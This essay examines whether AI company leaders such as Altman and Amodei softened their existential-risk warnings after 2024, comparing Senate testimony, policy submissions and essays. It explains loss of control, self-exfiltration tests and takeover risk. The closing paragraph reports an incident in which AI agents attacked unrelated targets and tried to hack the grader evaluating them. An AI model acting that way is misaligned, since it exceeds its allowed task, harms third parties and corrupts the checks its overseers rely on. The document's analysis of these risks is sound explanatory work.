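# Existential-risk warnings by AI company leaders since 2025

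## What the leaders had said by the end of 2024

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual worry is that a company will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, and that the system will then take over the research that produces more capable systems. This process, called recursive self-improvement, would lead to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. If the developers have failed at alignment (making the system pursue what they or its users intend), people may no longer be able to correct or stop it, and the worst outcome of that loss of control would be extinction.

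Some of the best-known people to warn of this risk run companies that build the technology. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, co-founded and runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Elon Musk runs xAI, which he announced in July 2023 and which makes Grok.

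Most other technology executives gave no such warnings. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a newsletter essay from December 2024, collects public remarks by the leaders of the largest technology companies. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone was overhyped. In a 2016 interview, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than "valid". Only Musk, among the heads of the very largest firms, had stated outright that AI poses an existential risk.

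### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists all three as chief executives of top AI labs. According to the release, the organisers verified signatures by email or personal contact. Altman had testified before a US Senate subcommittee two weeks before the statement.

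Of these four men, only Musk appears not to have signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement's web page displays several hundred names, including those of xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, but not his. More names are hidden behind a button, so this is not quite proof, but the organisers are unlikely to have left so famous a signatory out of their press release. Musk did sign an earlier open letter, in March 2023, which called for a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, compared the two texts on the day the second came out in May. Musk's letter warned of "potentially catastrophic effects on society", while the May statement referred to extinction but made no specific demand.

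The Center kept its text short on purpose. It explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct sentence would make this easier and let signatories see how many others agreed. The sentence gives no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would come about, so people who disagreed on all of these could sign it in good conscience. A signature from 2023 therefore shows that the signer was willing to sign a statement that used the word "extinction", but not how likely they thought extinction was.

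### Three grades of statement

Whether anyone later retreated from this position depends on what counts as the same kind of warning. Sorting statements into three grades, by what the speaker says may happen, helps to judge this.

An *extinction claim* is a statement that AI may kill all or most people or end humanity. Altman made one in February 2015 at the start of *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a post on his personal blog. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

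A *catastrophe claim* is a statement that AI may cause mass harm or escape human control, but not that it may end humanity. Amodei made one on a podcast, The Logan Bartlett Show, on 6 October 2023, when he spoke of the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Such a catastrophe could leave survivors, and Amodei did not say otherwise.

A *safety mention* refers to safety or alignment without naming a catastrophe. For example, in an interview that Fortune (2023) published on 26 September, Amodei explained what set Claude apart from its rivals: "we've tried to design Claude with safety and controllability in mind". He added that many early customers were businesses that wanted a model that did nothing unpredictable.

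Amodei made the two remarks ten days apart, and it is not plausible that his estimate of the danger changed much in between. He was addressing different questions, explaining a product in September and discussing where the technology might lead in October. Each grade therefore applies to a statement made on a particular occasion, not to the speaker, and a weak statement is poor evidence that the speaker has given up a stronger one.

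The words a speaker uses don't determine the grade either. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a Wall Street Journal event in May 2023 that AI posed an "existential risk", which he defined as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed". By that definition, his warning is a catastrophe claim. A speaker can also use the word "extinction" to deny that it is coming.

### The four baselines

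**Altman.** When Altman wrote his 2015 post, he headed Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. He ranked threats more by severity than by likelihood. He thought other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human being. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, reports that Altman said at Airbnb's Open Air conference that June that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime. In the same interview, he said that in President Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, which suggests that the joke reflected a real worry.

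By the end of 2023 Altman's tone had changed. Shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him that November, according to Obsolete, he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and said he expected the "best world ever." His September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, did not mention extinction, and by the newsletter's reading the only downside it specified was upheaval in the labour market. None of this strictly contradicts his 2015 post, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent can expect humanity to survive and still call AI the greatest threat there is. But before 2025 he had already shifted from volunteering warnings to volunteering reassurance.

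**Amodei.** In July 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reported a warning from Amodei about loss of control, which is a catastrophe claim. Three months later, on the podcast already mentioned, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. The figure is fairly secure, because NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) and Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All* quote the same words and range, though the two outlets otherwise have little in common. However, NewsBusters, a partisan conservative site, ran the quotation under a headline that gave AI a one-in-four chance of "destroying humans", which used only the top of the range and turned a catastrophe claim into an extinction claim.

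Amodei also put the chance that "everything goes fine" at 75 to 90 percent. The two ranges add up to exactly 100, so they allow for no outcome between a civilisational disaster and a good one. He was presumably speaking loosely, and the figures are best treated as rough. A year later, in October 2024, he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of some 14,000 words on how good the world could become if AI went well. Obsolete describes it as partly a conscious answer to his reputation as a "doomer", but still judges Amodei the most worried of the executives it surveyed, apart from Musk.

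**Hassabis.** The baseline for Hassabis is a statement about extinction that he signed in May 2023, which gave no numerical estimate. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, and Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, also signed, so the position was to some extent that of the laboratory's leadership. It is still a weak baseline, because signing someone else's words along with hundreds of other people commits a speaker to less than saying something of his own in front of an audience.

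**Musk.** According to Obsolete, by late 2024 Musk had been warning loudly about existential risk from AI for more than a decade. In spring 2023 he signed the March letter and said that AI could cause "civilisation destruction", which The Next Web (2023) listed among the alarms of those months. The phrase could be graded as a claim about extinction or about catastrophe. The cautious reading is catastrophe, because civilisation could end without humanity ending. Commentators commonly credit Musk with a 2024 estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would end humanity. This figure is less reliable than Amodei's. It gives a rough idea of Musk's view at the time, but it is not reliable enough to be a baseline for small changes in his later estimates.

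### When two p(doom) figures are comparable

Figures like these go by the name of p(doom), an informal term for a person's probability that AI ends in disaster. The term spread widely in 2023, and people often give their number without saying what the disaster is or by when it would happen. A complete estimate would have the form

P(E by T | C),

the probability that event E happens before date T, given conditions C. Two people who state the same percentage may disagree about the future, and two people who state different percentages may agree, unless E, T and C match.

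Because extinction is one kind of catastrophe, its probability cannot exceed that of catastrophe, but it may be much lower. Someone who puts civilisational catastrophe at 25 percent could consistently put extinction at 20 percent or at 1 percent. In May 2023, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) reported an estimate similar to Amodei's, but for an AI takeover with "many or most" humans dead. That is considerably more specific, and worse, than something going wrong on the scale of civilisation, so the similar ranges do not show that the two men were about equally worried.

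The period an estimate covers matters just as much. If the risk were a constant 1 percent a year, for example, it would add up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent, over ten years and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent, over fifty. Two forecasters who held this same view could report figures that differ by a factor of about four if one was asked about the next decade and the other about the next half-century. Amodei named no period in the words that NewsBusters and Newcomer quote.

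Conditions are the easiest of the three to overlook. A forecaster might give a 20 percent chance of an AI disaster if somebody builds superintelligence this century, no chance if nobody does, and a 50 percent chance that somebody will. Her unconditional figure is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent. She can truthfully answer "20" or "10", depending on how she understands the question. Estimates can also depend on other conditions, such as whether governments regulate the technology or whether the companies keep racing one another.

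A change in a leader's number is therefore evidence of a change of mind only if he was answering the same question both times, and often he was not. Sometimes the answer does not match the question even within a single exchange. In September 2025, Amodei was asked for his p(doom), which Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains as the probability that AI destroys humanity, and he gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". So the grade of a statement, which can be judged from the speaker's words alone, is usually a better measure than the percentage.

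### The claim of a retreat

Many observers believe that after 2024 the leaders of the AI companies stopped warning that their technology might end humanity and instead began to present AI policy as mainly a race for an economic or military lead, usually against China.

Obsolete had made an early version of the first half of this argument by the end of 2024. It said that as the companies grew, their founders came under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, and that fear of regulation was perhaps the strongest pressure. It also allowed for a more innocent explanation, that the founders had changed their minds after seeing how AI was developing. The leaders' public statements can show whether their warnings became fewer and milder, but they cannot easily show which explanation is right, since both predict that change.

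Evidence against the claim would be the same speaker making statements of the same grade, after 2024, to audiences that matter. The speaker must be the same because a new warning from Musk would not make up for silence from Altman. The grade must be the same because a company can publish a great deal about safety and still have dropped the subject of extinction. The audience must have some power over the companies or some stake in what they do, as legislators, investors, customers and the general public do. A leader who still speaks of extinction to interviewers who already share his worry, but no longer to a parliament, has stopped warning an audience that matters.

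Not mentioning extinction at a product launch is evidence that a leader has retreated from earlier warnings only if that leader would have mentioned it at a launch in 2023. Amodei's interview with Fortune suggests that he would not have. Comparing statements from similar occasions gives better evidence, such as an earlier and a later essay on the future of AI, or two answers to the same question.

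The leaders also started from different positions. Hassabis and Amodei both signed a statement about extinction risk in 2023, but Amodei's own words that year were mostly about catastrophe, so a warning of catastrophe from him in 2025 would be no weaker than his usual ones. For Altman, the comparison depends largely on the baseline. If he talked only of jobs and abundance in 2025, that would be a large retreat from his 2015 blog post or his May 2023 signature, but no change from *The Intelligence Age*.

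## The case that company leaders retreated

The strongest argument that the leaders retreated starts from what they asked governments to do. A chief executive risks far more by asking the Senate for an agency with the power to shut his company down than by saying that AI is dangerous. Such a request is therefore good evidence that he takes the danger seriously, and dropping it is good evidence that something has changed. On this view, company leaders told lawmakers in 2023 that AI could go badly wrong and asked for rules to match. By the spring of 2025 their systems had become far more capable, which by their own reasoning made the rules more urgent, but they were asking Washington for electricity, chips and as little interference as possible.

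Much of this case rests on Altman. In the introduction to *Transcript*, the text of a Senate hearing published by the news site Tech Policy Press, Lima-Strong (2025) wrote that the hearing "marked a notable shift in posture" for leaders such as Altman, who had embraced calls for regulation two years before. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a newsletter column from March 2025, made a similar point about the companies' submissions to the White House at the time. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience and a prominent critic of the AI companies, had already made a version of this criticism in May 2023, when he and Altman testified together. He told the senators that "missions drift" and that OpenAI, which had set out to benefit humanity without needing to make money, was largely beholden to Microsoft seven years later.

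These critics are mostly talking about policy and how much the companies care about safety, which is not quite the same as whether the leaders stopped warning of extinction. A leader could give up on licensing because he had lost faith in regulators and still believe that AI might end humanity. He could also ask for rules for years without mentioning extinction. Altman's policy requests to the Senate are therefore worth considering separately from what he told it about the danger.

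### From licensing to "disastrous"

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, called the hearing the first in a series intended to write the rules of AI. Altman said in his opening statement that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He suggested that companies might need a licence, and have to pass tests, before developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability.

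When Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses what they would do if they were king or queen for a day, Altman said he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the licence away. He would also set safety standards, with specific tests a model had to pass before deployment, and require audits by independent experts. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether losing the licence should put a company out of business, and Altman replied, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do." Peter Welch of Vermont compared the idea to licensing a nuclear reactor, which Altman called a great analogy.

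IBM, the other company on the panel, did not want to go this far. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, favoured rules for particular uses of AI and did not think the technology needed its own agency. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, summed up the companies' message as "stop me before I innovate again" and said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to plead for regulation.

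Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened by saying that America had to beat China. Cruz later asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. He said that AI systems depend on computing power, algorithms and data, and that if rules held American companies back on any of these, their products would get worse and people would use somebody else's.

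Altman had also gone from the company witness most willing to accept regulation to the least willing. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI. The heads of the chip designer AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave said yes, and so did Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

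Altman's attitude to slowing down had changed as well. In 2023 Josh Hawley of Missouri asked him about the open letter that called for a six-month pause. Altman opposed the pause, but said he expected there would be times when OpenAI found something it did not understand and really did need to stop. In 2025 Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming asked him about the AI bills then before state legislatures. Altman said several could pass and would slow the companies down, and he did not think slowing down was in anyone's interest at that time.

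The contrast between "licensing" and "disastrous" is a little less stark than it looks. According to Lima-Strong's summary, Altman applied "disastrous" to proposals that would make developers vet their systems before release, which is broader than the exchange itself. Cruz had used the word "heavy-handed" in his question, and few witnesses would defend heavy-handed regulation. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, immediately objected that he did not think anyone on his side was proposing European-style approval, and asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, some policy was good. He also agreed with Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota that regulation should depend on the level of risk, and he wanted a single light-touch federal framework instead of fifty state ones.

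Altman's 2023 proposal was also meant to spare start-ups, open-source developers and researchers working at a smaller scale. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that existing models did not require a licensing agency, and that the scheme was meant for systems that might emerge on the way to AGI. A defender could therefore say that he never supported broad prior approval, so he had nothing to retract in 2025.

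I don't think this defence is strong, because requiring a company to hold a licence before it releases a model is a form of prior government approval. If Altman still wanted a narrow version of it, Cruz's question was a natural opportunity to say so, and Schatz then gave him another, but he used neither. He had also told Hirono that the need for licensing depended on how close the technology was to AGI, so his support for it should have grown over time. By May 2025 he was talking to senators about AI tools that would help create their own successors.

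When Altman did explain himself, he talked about governments rather than AI. He told Schatz that policy could easily go too far, and that he had become "more afraid" of this as he learned more about how the world worked. That is a coherent reason to drop a proposal, even for someone who thinks AI is as dangerous as ever. Altman did not give any reason to think that AI had become safer.

Altman had already voiced some of this worry in 2023, when Welch asked what the perils of an AI agency might be. His first answer was that it could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He meant this as a caveat to a proposal he supported. Two years later he no longer made the proposal, and competition had become his main theme.

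### What Altman told senators about the danger

One rough way to check whether the warnings changed along with the policy is to count words. The table covers six terms.

| Term in Altman's spoken testimony | 16 May 2023 | 8 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| existential | 0 | 0 |
| extinction | 0 | 0 |
| catastrophe | 0 | 0 |
| superintelligence | 0 | 0 |
| safety | 13 | 2 |
| China | 1 | 0 |

The counts include only words Altman spoke, not his written testimony or other people's remarks. Related forms such as "catastrophic" would count, but "safe" does not count as "safety". The 2025 figures come from Tech Policy Press's lightly edited transcript of the whole hearing. The 2023 figures come from the official transcript and cover all but the closing part of the hearing, from Altman's opening statement to his exchange with Hawley about a pause. The 2023 count of 13 is therefore a minimum, and the zeros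 in that column apply only to the part covered.

Altman used the word "safety" much less often in the 2025 hearing than in the 2023 one, even though he answered questions at length in both. Six of his 13 uses in 2023 came in his opening statement, where a witness chooses his own subject. In 2025 he put his prepared opening aside and told a story about learning to program in an attic in St Louis, without using the word. He used it later when he compared AI users to airline passengers, who do not do their own safety testing, and when he said that OpenAI was proud of its safety record.

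The table's figures for China give the false impression that Altman cared less about competition with China in 2025 than in 2023. He spoke about American leadership throughout the 2025 hearing, said that "we want the whole world on the US stack", meaning everything from chips to applications, and mentioned the Chinese AI company DeepSeek four times. He didn't need to name China because the senators kept naming it. Any of the other counts could mislead in the same way, so they are only useful alongside the passages they come from.

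The zeros for 2023 are the most important part of the table because the claim of a retreat usually assumes that company leaders used to tell Congress that AI might wipe out humanity. Altman had an excellent opportunity to do that in 2023, when Blumenthal read out, almost word for word, Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, said that jobs were his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

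Altman answered the part about jobs. He expected a significant impact that was hard to predict, and he was optimistic about the jobs of the future. He added that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". He did not repeat or disown the 2015 sentence, nor did he correct the suggestion that it was about employment rather than humanity's continued existence.

When Marcus's turn came, he told the senators that he did not think Altman's worst fear was employment, that Altman had never told them what it was, and that they should find out. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he thought could happen in many ways. He added, "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

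Altman's warning of significant harm to the world is a catastrophe claim, since harm on that scale is mass harm, but it is very vague. He did not say what the harm would be or how it would come about, and his answer did not imply that humanity might end. His written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), opened with OpenAI's founding belief that "safe and beneficial AI offers tremendous possibilities for humanity", not with a warning.

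Altman came closer to discussing existential risk when he answered Senator Kennedy. Kennedy had asked the witnesses to assume, among other things, that some "berserk wing" of the AI community might use AI, intentionally or not, to "kill all of us". Altman linked his safety standards to that assumption. One useful test, he said, would check whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control. Such a test would be needed only if loss of control were possible. But Kennedy was the one who raised the possibility of AI killing everyone, and the witnesses were accepting it for the sake of argument.

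Near the end of the hearing, Altman said it had dealt mostly with current risks. He thought this was appropriate, but he wanted people also to discuss the challenges that more capable systems would bring, perhaps before long. Marcus, who was sitting next to him, then told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent in the room in a way that did not come across on television. This counts in Altman's favour, since Marcus had no wish to flatter him. It also suggests that Altman's manner conveyed more alarm than his words did, which may be one reason people remember the testimony as a stronger warning than the transcript contains.

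Two weeks later Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which used the word "extinction". He had not used the word at the Senate hearing that month, although a senator had all but invited him to. The later hearing therefore can't show that he retreated from an extinction claim made to the Senate, because there is no sign that he made one there.

In his answer to Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, Altman did to some extent drop a catastrophe claim. Fetterman told him that some people were worried about AI and asked about the singularity, a term for the point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can foresee the results. Altman said he was incredibly excited but also cautious. He said that tools people could not quite grasp would help build the next generation of tools, and that this felt like a new era of human history. People could make it wonderful, he said, but had to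 approach it with "humility and some caution".

Altman's answer to Fetterman is the best evidence in the hearing that his warnings had become milder, better than any of the word counts. Fetterman had asked about recursive self-improvement, under another name, and Altman described it accurately. In 2023 he had said that the technology could go quite wrong, but here he recommended caution without saying what to be cautious about. His answer is at most a safety mention, one grade below his answer to Blumenthal.

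Altman still talked about some risks. After an exchange about protecting children, he volunteered that society had to watch very carefully as people came to rely on AI for emotional support. He raised the privacy of people who confide in AI systems and warned about scams that use cloned voices. Gary Peters of Michigan said that Altman had told him in a private meeting the year before that AI could affect upwards of 70 percent of jobs, and Altman agreed that it could change the job market very fast. These harms are real, but none would threaten human survival. Of the witnesses, Smith of Microsoft mentioned the gravest danger. In an answer about chip exports, he said that the rules should stop buyers from using AI models to create a pandemic or a biological or nuclear weapon.

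The senators had a lot to do with the difference. In 2023 Altman described his worst fears only after Marcus complained that he was avoiding the question and Blumenthal turned back to him. Nobody pressed him like that in 2025. Tim Sheehy of Montana joked that he would sleep better about the Terminator now that he knew the witnesses were in charge, then asked them to say in five words or less what they needed from the government to win the race. If Marcus had not been there in 2023, Altman might well have warned of nothing worse than changes to jobs at that hearing too.

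The evidence that Altman's warnings became milder consists of a few sentences from each Senate hearing, and he made the 2023 statements only after others prompted him. The main change was in what he asked the Senate to do, and the evidence for that is much stronger. In 2023 he volunteered the idea of licensing in his first few minutes and defended it to one senator after another. In 2025 he dropped it and argued for something close to the opposite.

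### The March 2025 submissions to the White House

The other main evidence concerns companies more than individuals. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI soon after returning to office in January 2025. In February, his Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan, which was meant to strengthen America's position in AI and spare companies burdensome requirements. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all sent comments, which were due in mid-March.

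Platformer searched the companies' submissions for the word "safety". It found the word just once in the submissions from OpenAI and Google, each more than a dozen pages long, and not at all in Meta's. The word appeared in Anthropic's only in connection with the AI Safety Institute, a government body that worked on testing AI models. Vice President J.D. Vance had said in Paris the month before that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and Platformer concluded that the companies had taken the hint.

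They wrote instead about competition. OpenAI argued that American developers needed a legal right to train their models on copyrighted material. It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have free access to data and American ones do not. Meta used the race with China to argue against export controls on models that anyone can download. Platformer pointed out that both companies cited DeepSeek's success to support policies they had wanted before most people had heard of the Chinese company. Google asked that developers not be held responsible when customers misuse their models.

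Anthropic's submission shows that the count has the same weakness as the one for the Senate hearings. The word occurs in the submission only in an agency's name or in discussion of that agency, so by the count alone Anthropic hardly looks more concerned than the others. Yet the submission contains the clearest warning of mass harm that Platformer quotes from any of the four. Anthropic had tested DeepSeek's R1 model and reported that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, "even when formulated with a clearly malicious intent". Anthropic did not claim that R1 itself directly threatened national security, but said that a future model might, and that the government should be able to test new models quickly, whether foreign or American.

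This counts as a catastrophe claim, since biological weapons can kill very large numbers of people, but it is about what people might do with AI, not about AI escaping human control. Platformer compared Anthropic to a dog owner who hides a pill in peanut butter, because it had expressed its concern about AI in the national security language that the administration preferred. The writer disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, so his comparison between Anthropic and its rivals should be treated with some care. But he quotes the passage about R1 directly, and it supports his description. Someone at Anthropic evidently still wanted to warn the White House about mass casualties, and thought that pointing to a Chinese model was the way to be heard.

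The submissions have a more basic problem as evidence of a retreat, because they show where the companies stood on only one occasion. The fair comparison would be with submissions that the same companies made to the White House in 2023, when a different administration was asking different questions. Companies generally answer the question a government asks, and in this case the government had asked how to make America an AI powerhouse. A company answering that question would be likely to use the word "safety" rarely, whether or not it had changed its mind.

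Submissions like these also state a company's position, which its chief executive may not share. OpenAI's and Anthropic's are at least the official positions of companies that Altman and Amodei run. Google's is much weaker evidence of the views of Hassabis, who heads one of its laboratories. Meta's is not evidence of the views of any of the four men, and the comparison does not include xAI's position.

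### Beyond Washington in the spring of 2025

The submissions and the later hearing came within about eight weeks of each other, and both were addressed to the federal government, which has power over the companies. The case for a retreat is fairly good for that audience and period. Altman gave the Senate no warning of catastrophe, even when a senator asked him about the singularity. The companies' requests to the White House, as Platformer reports them, were overwhelmingly about competing and avoiding liability. The main exception is Anthropic's passage on biological weapons.

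Supporters of the retreat claim usually mean more broadly that the leaders gave up their old warnings everywhere and for good. Two sets of documents from one spring can't establish that, and there are signs against it. Musk discussed the risk in a March 2025 interview with Senator Cruz, who chaired the May hearing. Altman published an essay about superintelligence in June, a month after he had avoided the subject of catastrophe in the Senate. The request for regulation was the part of his 2023 position that he had most clearly given up, but it returned in another form in September 2026, when OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.

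## The case that the warnings continued, and Amodei's part in it

People who reject the claim that AI company leaders retreated from their warnings say that the leaders kept warning the public of disaster after 2024, and that some gave it a substantial probability. If so, the leaders did not simply retreat, and Altman's testimony and the companies' submissions show only what a few people told the federal government during one spring.

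Plenty of material supports the case that the warnings continued. In *AI*, an issue of his technology newsletter, Parekh (2026) observed that leaders of American AI laboratories had been writing essays since 2024 about what could go wrong, and he collected the views of fourteen people on one page. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* (November 2026) set recent warnings by Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk side by side. Axios reported that even Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", though he called himself optimistic.

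A long list of warnings doesn't show that company leaders kept warning about existential risk, because a warning may be about extinction, hackers or unemployment. A count of the word "safety" has the same problem. It is easiest to check whether one person's warnings stayed as severe in Amodei's case, because he gave public numerical estimates of the risk in 2023 and 2025, then published several long essays in 2026.

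### The 25 percent

On 17 September 2025 Amodei appeared with his co-founder Jack Clark at the AI+ DC Summit, a Washington conference run by the news outlet Axios. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked Amodei for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei said, but he gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well".

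It is less clear what the 25 percent covers. Axios supplied the definition of p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, and Amodei does not define "badly" in the remarks Axios quotes.

Amodei probably did not mean extinction alone. His two figures add up to 100 percent, as his ranges did in 2023, so together they cover every possible future. He also worries about futures in which people survive but live under an autocracy that uses AI to repress them. Such a future would not have gone really, really well, so it must belong to the 25 percent, and extinction can account for only part of that figure. His answer doesn't indicate how large a part. His probability of extinction would be 5 percent if he thinks one disaster in five would end humanity, and 20 percent if he thinks four in five would.

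The rest of the conversation also suggests that the 25 percent should not be quoted as Amodei's probability of extinction. In that afternoon's newsletter, Axios (2025) reported that he thought the government might have to support white-collar workers displaced by AI in the next one to five years. He said that Claude was already writing the "vast majority" of the code for future versions of itself. His harshest words were about the Trump administration's willingness to let American companies sell chips to China, which he said "could be the single most disastrous national security decision made in this term". The 25 percent probably covers all of these subjects.

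His answer is best graded as a catastrophe claim. "Really, really badly" would be too vague to count as one on its own, but he was answering a question about doom. A listener who took p(doom) to mean the end of humanity could easily have heard an extinction claim, and the words Axios quotes don't rule out that reading.

The answer also does not show that Amodei had become more worried since 2023. His earlier estimate was a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. His new estimate is 25 percent, the top of that range, but for a more loosely described outcome. The looser description covers more possible futures, which would raise the estimate even if his view of each danger stayed the same.

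Rai reports a more clearly defined estimate than Amodei's, from a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The experts estimated a 12 percent chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would have catastrophic outcomes in the next five years, assuming people take practical steps to reduce the risk. The study defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or harm on a comparable scale. Amodei gave no such definition, period or condition for his figure, so nobody can say whether he was more or less pessimistic than the experts.

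The exchange does show that Amodei was still giving warnings. Four months after Altman recommended "humility and some caution" to the Senate, Amodei told an audience in Washington that there was a one-in-four chance of things going very badly.

### The January 2026 essay

Amodei published his fullest account of the dangers, an essay of about 20,000 words, on 26 January 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer is asked what single question she would put to an alien civilisation. She says she would ask how the aliens survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei writes that the question fits humanity's situation, and that people are entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable".

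Amodei names three main routes to disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*: AI might seize power, autocratic states might use it for repression, or individuals might use it to create biological weapons. He argues that AI is unpredictable and will soon be "better than humans at essentially everything", perhaps within two years. He considers disaster plausible but not inevitable. His remedies include controls on chip exports to China, research into making AI safe, and laws that require companies to be open about what they are building.

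Amodei comes close to an extinction claim with the scene from *Contact*, because a civilisation that destroys itself has presumably come to an end. But he borrows the thought from a film character and applies it to humanity as a question. In his own words, the period "will test who we are as a species", which is much weaker than saying the species may die. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), based on an advance copy, summed up the warning as one of "civilization-level damage". He had described the same scale of harm on the podcast in 2023, and the grade is the same.

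Amodei may have had a tactical reason for avoiding stronger language. He urges his readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. In his view, some of the least sensible voices came to the fore when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024. They used language that reminded people of religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and a backlash was bound to follow. (He makes this complaint a few paragraphs after the aliens.)

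Someone who believes this will choose milder words even if his estimate of the danger hasn't changed. Supporters of the retreat claim could fairly reply that choosing milder words is exactly what they accuse the leaders of. But in the passage Amodei doesn't withdraw anything he had said himself. His own 25 percent isn't doomerism by his definition, because someone who gives things a 75 percent chance of going really well doesn't believe that doom is inevitable.

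Two early readers found little new in the warnings in Amodei's essay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called it "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work", and thought it was aimed at people who knew the basics but had not thought much about the subject. Both judgements are evidence against the view that Amodei had retreated from his earlier warnings.

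Over the following months he talked increasingly about time. In a podcast episode that year, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked him what had changed most since their conversation three years earlier. Amodei said the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, but he was surprised by how few people realised how close it was to the end of its exponential growth. He found it "absolutely wild" that they were still arguing about the same old political issues. His later policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The comparison explains why he thought the remedies he had proposed in January might come too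 late, though it doesn't describe a new danger.

### "We must slow the pace"

By September 2026 Amodei had decided that those remedies were not enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, names loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption as the main risks, much as before. He now also asks companies to slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable.

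He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. Unchecked, this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance.

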